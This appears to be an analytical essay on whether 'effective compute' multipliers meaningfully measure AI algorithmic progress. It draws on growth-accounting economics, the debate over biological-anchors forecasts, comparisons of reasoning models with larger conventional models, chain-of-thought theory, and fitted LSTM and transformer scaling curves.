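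Forecasters switch between units for convenience. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reports its results in years of AI progress, where a year is a tenfold growth in effective compute. It assumes that compute and software have each contributed half of recent progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress at the old pace. Inside its model, however, the unit is copies of an AI system. Software doubles when a company can run twice as many copies on the same hardware, or when its AI improves by an amount that is equally useful for research. The post assumes that training efficiency doubles every six months, and that software measured in copies doubles every three, because a smarter model is worth more than twice as many copies of the old one. The same software progress is therefore twice as fast when measured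 in copies as when measured in training efficiency.

Compute is the more convenient unit because a company can buy ten times as many operations but not two years of ideas, and because operations are easier to count than insights. That convenience doesn't show what caused the progress.

### The economists' residual

Economists met this problem when they tried to work out how much of a country's growth came from more workers and more machines. Robert Solow's 1957 article *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* gave the calculation its standard form. Output $Q$ depends on capital $K$ and labour $L$, and a factor $A(t)$ stands for everything that changes the output from given inputs:

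$$Q = A(t)\,f(K, L).$$

Nobody observes $A(t)$. Economists measure output growth, subtract the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of national income, and call the rest technical change, or the residual.

A year earlier, the economist Moses Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, had measured the residual. Between 1869–78 and 1944–53, net national product per head roughly quadrupled, while hours worked per head fell by 6% and capital per head tripled. Abramovitz combined these two inputs into an index of how much product per head would have grown if resources had stayed as productive as in a base period. The index rose by 14%, so productivity must have risen by about 250% to account for the rest. Since economists knew little about why productivity rises, he called the result "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about the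 causes of growth.

The index depended on the base period, just as the compute multiplier depends on its reference. With the 1920s as the base, inputs rose by 14%. With the 1870s, they rose by 44%, and the rise in productivity fell to 175%. Abramovitz noted that switching fully to the 1870s would also have meant valuing output at 1870s prices, which would probably have pushed the productivity figure back up, and he concluded that the choice didn't matter much for his question. The growth in inputs was too small to explain a quadrupling with either base.

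Abramovitz left the residual outside the inputs, as a quantity to explain. Effective compute puts it back in, by multiplying the input by whatever the input fails to explain. We can do the same with his figures. Take the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in which output is a product of powers of the inputs, and use his approximate weights of three for labour and one for capital:

$$Q = A\,K^{1/4}L^{3/4} = K^{1/4}\,(A^{4/3}L)^{3/4} = (A^{4}K)^{1/4}\,L^{3/4}.$$

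His growth rates then imply that $A$ rose by a factor of about 3.2. In the middle expression, this makes each hour of work count as 4.7 hours, and in the last one it makes each unit of capital count as about 100 units. An economist could say that American growth came from "effective labour" or from "effective capital", and nobody could use the data to refute either description.

This freedom is a special property of the Cobb-Douglas function. In general, economists can write technical change as a multiplier on labour only if it has the same effect on output as multiplying every hour of work by some factor, and that factor doesn't depend on how much labour and capital the economy has. If a haulage firm needs exactly one driver for each lorry, doubling the load each lorry carries doubles the firm's deliveries. No number of extra drivers could do that without extra lorries, so the improvement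 can't be written as a multiplier on drivers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models how better AI could speed up AI research, states the corresponding condition for compute. It treats an AI system's capability as a function of algorithmic efficiency times training compute. A 1% improvement in either then raises capability by the same amount, so economists who know how capability responds to compute also know how it responds to better algorithms. The paper adds that this symmetry holds only if algorithmic progress is scale-free, meaning that it works equally well for small and large training runs. If it isn't, scaling laws show the effect of compute but not the effect of ideas.

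For each date $t$ and size of run $C$, we can nearly always find a multiplier $m(C,t)$ that makes the old method match the new one, and the proof needs nothing more. Writing the multiplier as $A(t)$ assumes that it is the same for every size of run. This is a much stronger condition, and it can be false because it is a claim about how AI works.

Economists can also shrink the residual by widening the definition of an input. Abramovitz thought the usual measures understated the growth of resources. In his view, capital should include any use of resources that raises future output, such as spending on health, education and research, and even some spending on food, clothing and recreation. Labour statistics could give more weight to the hours of educated workers. He still expected "a huge area to be explained as an increase in productivity", since much useful knowledge grows without anyone paying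 for it.

AI researchers face the same choice about which compute to include. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho's post gives the example of DistilBERT, which was distilled from the language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. If we count only DistilBERT's training, the compute multiplier is around 30. But DistilBERT couldn't exist without BERT, and if we also count BERT's training, the total is 103% of the original compute for slightly worse performance. Whether distillation is a large software advance or a small loss therefore depends on which compute we count.

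### What the definition leaves to measurement

Bomb makers state the yield of a nuclear weapon in tonnes of TNT. By definition, every explosion has a TNT equivalent, and a bigger explosion has a larger one. A yield of 15,000 tonnes is still informative, because it could have been 150 and somebody had to measure it. But the figure doesn't mean that the bomb contains TNT, and 15,000 tonnes of TNT would reproduce the blast without the radiation.

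Effective compute can be defended in the same way. The proof shows that an improvement has a multiplier above 1, but not how large the multiplier is. The yearly rates in the estimates that Ho collected range from roughly 1.1 to 300, including error bars. A forecaster needs to know the size because if software progress is close to 1.1-fold a year, a company with a fixed budget will hardly advance without more chips, while if it is close to 300-fold, the company's hardware will hardly matter for a while.

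So the critic has shown that one sentence is empty, but the numbers still carry information. How much depends on what else people take them to mean. Davidson and colleagues could list multipliers for tools, prompts and datasets without claiming anything about what drives AI progress. People who use the same numbers to argue that ideas are dispensable are making a further claim, which doesn't follow from the definition.

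### Three readings of the scaling claim

The three possible meanings of "AI progress is scaling" would each need different evidence to overturn them.

| Reading | What it claims | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Better systems have more effective compute | Nothing, wherever the reference curve reaches the new performance |
| Counterfactual | The old method with $m$ times the compute would have done as well | A run of the old method at that size that does worse |
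| Causal | More compute produced the gain | Evidence that the gain came from something else |

The counterfactual reading can be true by definition. If $m$ is whatever ratio makes the two methods match, the old method would have matched with $m$ times the compute. The reading becomes a substantive claim when somebody fixes $m$ beforehand, from a smaller run, another benchmark or a fitted curve, and applies it to a run that nobody has carried out. Most published multipliers are used this way. Ho notes that data on existing models can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its time.

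The causal reading can be false even when the counterfactual is true. Suppose a laboratory gets a better model by cleaning its training text, using the same compute as before. Suppose also that three times the compute would have produced the same improvement with the old text. The cleaner text still caused the improvement, although more compute could have. In the same way, if a driver arrives an hour early by taking a shorter route, we credit the route even if driving faster might have saved the same hour.

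Counting ideas as compute multipliers can also understate the contribution of compute. Some ideas work much better in large models than in small ones, and Ho suspects that a good part of measured software progress came from running a few such ideas at ever larger scale. In that case, the multiplier grew because compute grew. Abramovitz raised the same possibility about the American economy. If larger economies are more productive because they allow more specialisation, then growth in inputs caused some of the rise in productivity, even though the calculation counts all of it in the residual. Compute also helps researchers find ideas by letting them run more experiments. A ratio of compute is therefore not enough to separate these contributions, and the section "How much of the gain came from compute, from data and from ideas" covers the evidence.

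Earlier advocates of scaling mixed these readings. Amodei's shifting curve is mostly bookkeeping, with the added assumption that a multiplier is the same at every budget. Kokotajlo's scenario is about a counterfactual, and Sutton's history is about causes. Evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others.

### When the counterfactual says something

Suppose a laboratory announces that a new method is "worth 3× compute". For this to be useful away from the experiment that produced it, the number must meet four conditions:

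1. It is finite, so that some amount of compute lets the old method catch up. The evidence comes in "The case that some advances have no price in compute".
2. It stays constant with scale. The evidence comes in "Does a multiplier keep its size as models grow?".
3. It holds across tasks.
4. It combines with other multipliers by multiplication. The evidence on this condition and on tasks comes in "Does one multiplier hold for all tasks, and can multipliers be multiplied?".

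The proof assumed that the multiplier is finite when it supposed that the reference curve reaches $p^*$. People who want to know what a laboratory could have done need the stricter assumption that the required compute is attainable. A multiplier of 10³⁰ is finite, but no one could ever replace an idea with 10³⁰ times as much compute.

Constancy means that the new curve is the old one moved sideways. If $P_1$ is the new method's scaling curve, then

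$$P_1(C) = P_0(mC) \quad \text{for every } C,$$

so on a logarithmic axis every point moves by the same distance, $\log m$. Take a reference method with excess loss $kC^{-a}$ and a new one with excess loss $k'C^{-b}$. Setting the new method's loss at $C$ equal to the old method's at $mC$ and solving gives

$$m(C) = \left(\frac{k}{k'}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a-1}.$$

The multiplier is constant only if the exponents $a$ and $b$ are equal. With the exponents 0.10 and 0.11 from the earlier example, the multiplier is $C^{0.1}$, which is 10 for a run of 10¹⁰ units and 100 for a run of 10²⁰. A changing multiplier doesn't make the counterfactual false, but we would have to know how the multiplier varies with $C$ to say how much compute the old method needs at a new size.

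One way to check whether a multiplier is constant is to measure it starting from the old method's run and again starting from the new one's, since a constant multiplier comes out the same either way. The short blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* says that people often treat the two measurements as the same thing, and that there is little reliable experimental evidence on whether they agree.

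Distillation fails this test. Ho points out that if a laboratory has only trained models with up to 10²⁵ operations, distillation can reproduce their abilities with far fewer operations, but it doesn't help the laboratory surpass those abilities using the same 10²⁵ operations. So a multiplier of 30 on a small distilled model doesn't turn a run of 10²⁵ operations into an effective run of 3 × 10²⁶.

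For the multiplier to hold across tasks, an idea has to help most where compute helps most. Suppose the score on task $j$ rises by $b_j$ points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new method adds $d_j$ points at equal compute. The multiplier on that task is

$$m_j = 10^{\,d_j/b_j},$$

which is the same for all tasks only if the gains $d_j$ are proportional to the slopes $b_j$. If tenfold compute adds 20 points on a coding test and 5 on a translation test, then an idea with a multiplier of 10 must add 20 and 5 as well. An idea that adds 10 points to both has a multiplier of about 3 for coding and 100 for translation. No single run of the old method would match it. At 3 times the compute the old method would be worse at translation, and at 100 times it would be much better at coding.

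Estimates of how fast algorithms are improving can differ greatly depending on what is measured. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* compares the loss of language models on test text with the length of text that a model can take in at once. The loss has improved fairly steadily, while the length grew slowly until a technique called FlashAttention arrived around 2022, and then rose sharply.

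Multiplication is a separate condition because two ideas can do the same job. Let idea $X$ have a multiplier $m_X$ over the reference method and idea $Y$ a multiplier $m_Y$. With both ideas in use, the combined method is worth $m_X m_Y$ if $Y$ provides the same multiplier when it is added to $X$ as when it is added to the reference method:

$$P_{XY}(C) = P_X(m_Y C) = P_0(m_X m_Y C).$$

Only the first equality can fail. Two filters that remove the same junk from the training text might each have a multiplier of 3 and still have only 3 together. Two ideas can also have a combined multiplier larger than the product of their separate ones. In either case the combined method still has a multiplier, by the proof at the start, but it isn't the product of the two measured separately.

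Hernandez and Brown observed that gains in hardware and in algorithmic efficiency multiply. If a chip performs twice as many operations per dollar and an algorithm needs half as many operations, the same result costs a quarter as much. This reasoning doesn't extend to two algorithms whose gains might overlap.

We can't use the best-known estimates to check whether the conditions hold, because their methods assume some of them. The model of Ho and colleagues, for example, assumes a finite multiplier that doesn't vary with scale. Ho now says that fitted models of this kind tend to assume away any dependence on scale, and that studies tracking the compute needed for a fixed capability have too few good data points to detect it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to make direct estimates for starting models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute. To test the conditions,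 researchers have to train the old method with more compute and compare the results.

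## The case that some advances have no price in compute

The proof that every improvement has a compute multiplier assumed that the old method would catch up eventually. For several of the most important changes of recent years, that assumption may fail. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorted progress in language models into five groups. Four of them hold better learning algorithms, techniques for handling long texts, faster code and better data. The fifth holds changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'":

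- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer;
- reasoning, in which a model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and the training that makes this work;
- multimodality, the ability to handle images or sound as well as text;
- tools and interfaces.

Byrnes had no doubt that these changes matter, but he thought they had little to do with claims such as "the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months".

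A commenter on the post replied that most of the list can be quantified. Feedback and reasoning training raise benchmark scores, so a much smaller model with them can match a larger model without them, and the ratio of their sizes gives a multiplier. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) provides good evidence for this. It found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But the commenter also wrote that reinforcement learning had made advanced mathematics and programming possible, which were "far out of reach" for GPT-3 and GPT-4. If they were out of reach for a GPT-4 of any size, there is no larger model to compare the smaller one with, and the multiplier can't be calculated.

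Byrnes answered that he had only been asking whether these changes help to explain the published rates of progress. He thought they don't, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and because Amodei's wording about compute multipliers didn't sound to him as if it covered feedback or reasoning training. Whether RLHF counts as an efficiency gain depends on the measure of performance. It doesn't make a model better at predicting ordinary text, so its multiplier is about 1 at best when measured by loss, but very large when measured by which answers people prefer. Gundlach and colleagues similarly treat instruction training as making a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient.

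### When the division has no answer

Suppose the reference method's score climbs towards a ceiling $S$ that it never passes:

$$P_0(C) = S - k\,C^{-a}.$$

A new method scores $p^*$. Setting $P_0(C') = p^*$ gives the compute that the reference method would need,

$$C' = \left(\frac{k}{S - p^*}\right)^{1/a}.$$

As $p^*$ approaches $S$, the denominator shrinks towards zero and $C'$ grows without limit. If $p^*$ equals or exceeds $S$, no value of $C'$ solves the equation.

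Suppose a reference method now scores 60 on some test, with $a = 0.1$. The table gives the multiplier for a better method trained with the same compute, under two guesses about the score at which the reference method levels off.

| Score of the new method | Multiplier if the ceiling is 80 | Multiplier if the ceiling is 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1,024 | 165 |
| 75 | 1 million | 9,500 |
| 79 | 10 trillion | 1.6 million |
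| 81 | none | 91 million |

Compute multipliers become absurdly large well before they cease to exist. A laboratory whose best run scored 60 would also struggle to tell a ceiling of 80 from one of 85, but that difference determines whether the new method in the bottom row has a compute multiplier.

Gundlach and colleagues allow for this plateau in their definition, and it is a problem for the bookkeeping reading of the scaling claim. Effective compute isn't defined for a system above the plateau, so we can't say that such a system has more of it than the systems below.

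People who say that an advance "can't be bought with compute" may mean any of these:

- **A ceiling in principle.** The reference method would never match the new one with any amount of compute.
- **An unattainable bill.** The amount is finite but nobody could ever pay it. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, gave the example of a Go program that searches every possible continuation of the game. It would play perfectly, and it would need vastly more compute than the world has, since Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. In that sense every Go program since has only been more efficient. He compared this to reaching space by standing a ship on its end and climbing it.
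- **An unmeasured bill.** Nobody has trained the reference method at the necessary size, so the figure comes from extending a curve, or there is no figure.

Whether an old method could get enough compute to match a new one depends on how fast compute budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the old method would need 1.6 years of growth to match a multiplier of 10, about ten years to match a multiplier of a million, and 21 years to match the multiplier of 10 trillion in the table. Long before those 21 years had passed, the training run would cost more than the world economy produces, unless chips became far cheaper.

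### The dispute over 2020 FLOP

Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI. The report first used comparisons with the human brain and with evolution to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, a quantity that came to be called "2020 FLOP". In its forecast, better algorithms reduce this requirement each year, while cheaper chips and larger budgets increase the compute that developers can buy. The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. A later model from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had commissioned Cotra's report, also counts all algorithmic progress as growth in effective compute.

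Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, criticized the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with its defenders. He argued that the hardware needed for general intelligence depends on what researchers know, and that nobody can graph the growth of that knowledge. He therefore considered compute estimates based on today's methods about as useful as noting that the brain runs on 20 watts. In his view, the builders of a future system would use a different method that "eats computing power in a different way", rather than run 2020 methods faster.

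Yudkowsky then checked the convention against history. At the report's rate of algorithmic progress, which halves compute requirements every two to three years, methods would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. So a team using the techniques of 2006 should be able to reproduce any deep learning result of 2021 with 50 times the compute. By the same reasoning, a team without transformers, which date from 2017, should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. He found both conclusions absurd.

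Part of this objection depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* put that rate at about 200% a year, against the roughly 30% that Cotra had assumed. Over fifteen years, 30% a year gives a factor of 51, while 200% gives a factor of 14 million. With 14 million times the compute, the conclusion about 2006 is no longer obviously absurd. The GPT-2 example also turned out to have a finite compute multiplier, though one much larger than two. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the curves of small models and estimated that the transformer had about a 77-fold advantage over the older LSTM networks at 2017 compute levels.

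The rest of Yudkowsky's objection is about methods that could not use more compute, so a higher rate doesn't answer it. In 2007, the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. A modern engineer would train one larger model instead, but according to Yudkowsky, in 2007 "there just wasn't a standard way" to use much more compute to get better results. Wider neural networks helped little, and deeper ones didn't work. With 14 million times the compute, the team could have averaged 1.5 billion models, but the predictions would hardly have improved.

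Cotra recognized this kind of change and distinguished steady, incremental progress from breakthroughs that take a problem from "astronomically large" or "impossible" to broadly feasible. But she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model.

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the estimate. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he argued that the report gives a bound and doesn't predict the method. If there are several routes to transformative AI, and route $i$ needs compute $C_i$, then developers need only

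$$C_{\text{needed}} = \min(C_1, C_2, C_3, \dots).$$

The compute needed for any one route is therefore an upper limit on the compute needed for the most efficient route. By the time anyone has enough compute for the brute-force route, somebody will have taken it or found one that needs less. A new paradigm can only make the estimate too high, which Cotra had acknowledged for the long run.

This is a good answer as long as $C_1$ is finite. If the brute-force route levels off before it reaches the goal, no amount of compute is enough and $C_1$ sets no limit. Yudkowsky suspected that the route would level off. He expected the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky didn't expect the exact design to work either, but thought that "something not too far off" probably would. He also saw less reason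 to expect a new paradigm by 2040, since deep learning had been the main source of breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

They were partly talking about different reference methods. Epoch AI's summary of the report defines the requirement with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, which sounds like a fixed recipe. In the Open Philanthropy model, researchers get up to five years to experiment with the new amount of compute before they design the training run. A fixed recipe can easily have a limit that more compute won't overcome. Researchers with five years and an enormous computer would look for ways around that limit, and some of what they found would count as new ideas under any other accounting.

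Neither man has clearly won. Nobody has scaled the exact design of GPT-3 to the size of a brain. Later models with more pretraining kept improving past GPT-4, though with newer recipes, so the early saturation Yudkowsky expected did not appear where he expected it. He also said that mixture-of-experts networks might upset the calculation, though he doubted they would lead anywhere. They are now common, and Byrnes estimates that they are worth two or three times the compute, which makes them an ordinary multiplier. Reasoning is a better candidate for the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it changed when a model uses compute as well as how much.

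### Reasoning models against bigger models

A reasoning model has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, an Epoch AI article, that the shift from conventional models was equivalent to using about 10 times as much pretraining compute. On this estimate, a feasible increase in pretraining compute could have produced a similar gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite the figure and add that the gains come with substantially higher inference costs.

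A single average hides large differences between tasks, as OpenAI's own results show. In February 2025 the company released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which it had improved mainly by scaling up pretraining. The release included scores for GPT-4o, an older conventional model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model sold at a few per cent of GPT-4.5's price per word.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of any of these models. The last column shows how many times GPT-4o's training compute the old approach would need to match o3-mini, assuming that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much as GPT-4o and that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

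| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | Compute to match o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics contest | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% | about 700× |
| GPQA, graduate-level science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% | about 30× |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% | about 0.1× |

If GPT-4.5 took only five times GPT-4o's compute, the first two figures fall to about 100 and 11. The exact numbers are therefore unreliable, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Reasoning helped far more than the scale-up in contest mathematics and somewhat more in science. The small reasoning model did much worse than either conventional model on obscure facts, which a model usually can't work out by thinking for longer if it hasn't stored them.

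The mathematics row looks like a large finite multiplier, since scaling took GPT-4.5 a good part of the way. However, the row covers only one step of scaling. The figure of 700 is an extrapolation over almost two more steps of the same size, and a score can't keep rising in a straight line.

ARC-AGI-1 is a harder case. It is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet designed it in 2019 to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, reported that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5 later reached about 10%. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute per puzzle. The best reasoning models of 2026 solve nearly all of the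 puzzles.

If ten times the compute adds five points, as the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would suggest under the same assumption, the old approach needs about 13 further tenfold steps to reach 75.7%. If GPT-4o took about as much compute as GPT-4, then GPT-4.5 took around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 13 more steps come to around 10³⁹, which is closer to Cotra's estimate for repeating evolution, 10⁴¹, than to any past training run. But scores on puzzles with right and wrong answers often stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, so a straight line is surely the wrong curve here, and we can't tell from two low scores where the climb would have begun. OpenAI had also included most of the public practice puzzles in the training of the model that scored 75.7%, so some of the jump may be familiarity with the format.

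One result from June 2024 is evidence against a ceiling. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write around 8,000 short programs per puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. He reported 50% on a public set of puzzles, and ARC Prize measured 43% on tasks that it had held back. The same model had scored 5% when it simply answered, and the improvement used no extra training compute. Much of what looked like a missing ability could be obtained with a great deal of inference compute, a program interpreter and a person who knew how to organise the search.

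### What writing out steps adds

Some theorists have tried to prove that there is a limit to what a model can do when it answers immediately. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do an enormous number of operations in parallel, but the layers run in order, so a model that answers immediately can take only as many consecutive steps as its layers allow. When the model writes an intermediate result, it reads that result back and runs through all its layers again, so each word it writes adds another round of consecutive steps.

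A model can be asked for the final order of five cups after $n$ shuffles. If it writes out the order after each shuffle, it only has to apply one shuffle at each step, which is easy for a small network. If it answers at once, it has to combine all $n$ shuffles within its fixed depth.

Three groups of researchers have turned this intuition into theorems:

- Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer of bounded depth can't directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer of constant size can do both by writing out the steps.
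- Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. A number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little. If the model may write polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.
- Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that a transformer of constant depth that writes about $T$ steps can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can solve.

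The results about what a transformer cannot do assume that its depth stays fixed as problems get longer, that its size grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's length, and that its numbers have limited precision. The theorem about arithmetic also assumes that certain shallow circuits (the class TC⁰) are weaker than slightly deeper ones (the class NC¹), which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The theorems are about which networks exist, so even when some network could solve a problem by writing out steps, training may fail to find it.

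What these theorems imply about compute multipliers depends on how a developer would use more training compute. If the developer can only make the network wider, its accuracy on problems of unlimited length has a ceiling. But a real test contains problems of limited length, and a wide enough network could in principle store every answer, so passing that test takes a finite, though possibly astronomical, amount of compute. A developer could also add layers. Tracking the cups takes surprisingly few, because the network can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles.

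Other problems don't appear to have a shortcut. Li and colleagues tested small transformers on repeated squaring, which means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, and repeating the process on the result. Cryptographers have built time-lock puzzles on the belief that nobody can speed this up by working in parallel. A model that had to give the result of a million squarings without writing out any steps would need something like a million layers' worth of consecutive work. That requirement is finite, but no laboratory will build such a network.

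These results make a strong case that writing out steps is more than an ordinary compute multiplier for a model that would otherwise answer immediately. They provide much less evidence about reasoning training, because GPT-4o could already write out steps when asked. The theorems therefore don't separate GPT-4o from o3. Reasoning training taught models to write far longer chains of steps and use them well, by checking their work and abandoning bad approaches. Experiments are needed to determine how much pretraining it would take to teach the same habits.

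### The bill for answers

Performance depends on both training compute $C$, which developers use once, and inference compute $c$, which they use for every answer, so we can write it as $P(C, c)$. A statement such as "reasoning is worth ten times the pretraining compute" compares a model at $(C, rc)$, which uses $r$ times the usual inference compute, with a conventional model trained with $10C$. A figure that omits $r$ leaves out the extra inference compute.

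Developers were trading training compute against inference compute before reasoning models. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), published by Epoch AI, reviews several techniques for doing this, including searching ahead in a game, sampling many answers and choosing the best, and changing the balance between a network's size and the amount of its training text. Many of them let a developer use around a tenth of the training compute in exchange for roughly ten times as much inference compute. Much larger trades were possible when answers were easy to check, as with short programs, because a model can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. Greenblatt's result on ARC-AGI-1 is an example.

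Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) measured how training compute trades off against search during play in the board game Hex. Ten times more training compute allowed about 15 times less search at the same strength. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) found a similar tradeoff for a language model on mathematics problems. On questions the model already had some chance of solving, it could outperform a model about 14 times larger by using inference compute well. On the hardest questions, more inference helped very little, and more pretraining was a better use of compute.

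We can compare the two bills with a simple calculation. Let $m$ be the compute multiplier of the reasoning method and $N$ the number of answers the developer will serve. The conventional model trained with $mC$ is also a larger network. If its parameters and its training text grew in equal proportion, each of its answers costs $\sqrt{m}$ times as much. The two bills are then

$$\text{conventional: } mC + N\sqrt{m}\,c, \qquad \text{reasoning: } C + N r c.$$

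They are equal when

$$N = \frac{(m-1)\,C}{(r-\sqrt{m})\,c}.$$

Suppose a training run uses 10²⁵ FLOP, an ordinary answer uses 10¹⁵ FLOP, the multiplier is 10, and reasoning chains make an answer use 30 times as much compute. These numbers are invented but plausible in size. The reasoning model uses less compute overall until it has given about 3.4 billion answers, which a popular chatbot can do within days. After that, the larger conventional model would have used less compute in total, if it really performed as well. A multiplier of 10 on training compute can therefore coincide with higher total compute use.

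Effective training compute covers only the compute used to train a model, not the compute used to run it. A forecaster can use it to estimate when a laboratory can train a model of a given ability, but also needs $r$ to estimate how many copies of that model the laboratory could run.

### Step changes and large multipliers

The clearest step changes are cases where the old system lacks information. A text-only model asked what a photograph shows can do no better than the best guess from the wording of the question, however long its developers train it. This limit holds in principle, and Byrnes was right that "efficiency" is the wrong word for removing it. Someone could make it a matter of compute by writing the pixel values out as text and training on those, but that person would already have had the idea of giving the model images.

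Tools also differ in whether more training compute could replace them. A search engine can supply today's news, which a model could not learn from any amount of training on older text, so its benefit on questions about the news has no equivalent in training compute. A calculator only does arithmetic that a larger model might have done itself, so it counts as an ordinary compute multiplier, though it can be a large one.

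It is harder to say whether RLHF has a compute equivalent. Ouyang and colleagues observed that making language models bigger doesn't by itself make them better at following a user's intent, which suggests that the reference curve is close to flat. If it is, a size ratio of more than a hundred is a poor guide to the true multiplier, which could be any larger number or might not exist. But the curve may still rise, because users can get a plain model to follow instructions better by showing it examples in the prompt, and larger models learn more from such examples. Nobody has trained a plain model large enough to find out, so we don't know whether a multiplier exists or how large it is.

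Counting operations misses other gains. Byrnes notes that the original transformer could in principle read texts of any length, but that beyond a fairly short length it would need so much memory that the chips would sit almost idle. Later techniques removed this bottleneck, and he knows of no good estimate of what they are worth. FlashAttention, which reorganises how chips handle memory, made some training setups about three times faster without changing the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues count it among the advances that a measure based on FLOP leaves out. By that measure its compute multiplier is exactly 1, but a developer who pays for chips by the hour would have to spend up to three times as much money without it.

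Some apparent ceilings disappear with better tuning. Researchers long believed that plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest rule for adjusting a network, was inherently worse for transformers than a more elaborate rule, Adam. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer trained with the simple rule on larger batches of text, and they measured a gap of 1.67 between the two rules. But they also cite recent work in which the right settings left only a small gap. A plateau in a published scaling curve might therefore reflect a lack of effort on an unfashionable method. This is especially likely for the methods of 2006, which hardly anyone has tried to scale since.

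Reasoning training is most likely a large but finite compute multiplier for science questions, where plain scaling was already producing gains of similar size. For contest mathematics the multiplier is probably finite too, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. For puzzles like ARC-AGI-1, nobody has measured how much training compute scaling without reasoning training would need, and the amount may be unattainable, although inference compute and a good search procedure can replace much of it. A laboratory could learn more by giving a large model without reasoning training the same inference budget as a smaller reasoning model, on problems that neither has practised. GPT-4.5 suited that experiment, but OpenAI's published comparison did not equalise inference compute.

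## Does a multiplier keep its size as models grow?

Even when an old method can catch up with a new one, a multiplier measured at one size carries over to larger runs only if the two scaling curves have the same slope. Researchers have to train both methods at several sizes to check this.

### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach and colleagues did this with three families of small language models, which they trained on the same web text:

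- an LSTM built to a strong recipe from 2017;
- a "Retro Transformer", in which they undid four later improvements to imitate an early transformer;
- a "Modern Transformer" with those four improvements.

The models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. For each family, the team searched for the best learning rate at a range of sizes, so that poor tuning would not put any family at a disadvantage. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Among runs that used at least 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team kept those with the lowest loss for their compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the remaining loss.

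| Family | Fitted excess loss |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

Ten times the compute cuts the LSTM's excess loss by 14% and the Modern Transformer's by 19%. To get the multiplier function, we ask how little compute, $C/f(C)$, the Modern Transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with $C$:

$$86.2\left(\frac{C}{f(C)}\right)^{-0.093} = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}.$$

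Solving for $f$ gives

$$f(C) \approx 2.4\times10^{-4}\;C^{\,0.28}.$$

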